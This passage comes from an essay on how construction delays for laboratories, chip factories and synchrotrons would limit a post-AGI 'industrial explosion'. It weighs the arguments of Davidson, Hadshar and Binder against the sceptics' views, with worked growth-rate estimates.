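| Chip factory in the United States | 38 months | 8 | 80 |
| Synchrotron (NSLS-II) | 9 years | 511 | Over 260,000 |

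The assumed growth rates look manageable for workcells in existing rooms, until those rooms are full. Ginkgo's Boston laboratory, for example, roughly doubled its number of robot carts in five months. Doubling the number of laboratory buildings every year would require a construction industry many times larger than the one that builds laboratories now. Doubling the number of synchrotrons every year is implausible, unless AI finds a much quicker way to build them or a way to do without them.

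Few physical products have grown at the assumed rates for long. Davidson and Hadshar cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, and those doubled about every two years. All three are mass-produced, so they are a better guide to the growth of pipetting robots than to that of pilot plants.

### The disputed delay

The two sides differ most clearly over the delay between spending money on a facility and using it. A sceptic would start from the averages for real projects, such as about three years for a new American laboratory. Proponents start from the fastest projects on record and assume AI will make their speed normal. They have three main arguments.

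**AI-run construction.** About half of the three years it takes to plan and build an American laboratory goes on planning, much of it desk work such as drawings, cost estimates and applications. AI could plausibly do most of that in weeks without robots, leaving about 19 months of building. Removing regulators, as Binder's fastest case does, would save less time because most laboratories need few permits.

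Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to switch to making robots, so the first doublings wouldn't depend on new buildings. Binder tested a broader version of this idea and found that it saves a few months at most, even if builders could reuse an unrealistically large share of the old capital. Most buildings and machines are already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing. Individual laboratories can gain much more from conversion, as the pandemic laboratories did, but often at the expense of other research.

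The third argument is about robot labour. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Ten thousand robots, each working 8,000 hours a year, could supply the 30 to 40 million hours of work for a large chip factory in about five months, if the work could be divided among that many robots. But people would have to build the first robot factories, and probably the first new laboratories too. Human construction times are therefore the better guide for the first year or two. After that, construction may be faster than any on record.

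Sceptics also doubt that an economy would behave like Binder's planner. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows that rapid growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Other economists expect much slower change for reasons unrelated to construction. Charles Jones and Tonetti fitted a model to the history of automation in the United States. In their model, automation speeds up growth over the next 75 years, but "remarkably" slowly.

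Binder's formula can be used to estimate how much construction time slows growth. Builders spend money throughout a project, so the average dollar is spent about half the construction schedule before completion. In an economy that would otherwise double every year, a six-month schedule lengthens the doubling time to 14 months and a three-year schedule lengthens it to 21. After ten years, the economy would be about 390 times its original size with the six-month schedule and about 48 times with the three-year one. Either would be extraordinary by historical standards, so even the sceptics' delay doesn't rule out an industrial explosion.

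The delay matters more in a short takeoff. If the takeoff lasted one year and laboratories took three years to plan and build, none started during the takeoff would open before it ended. If they took six months, the first would open halfway through, leaving time for only two rounds of a three-month battery test.
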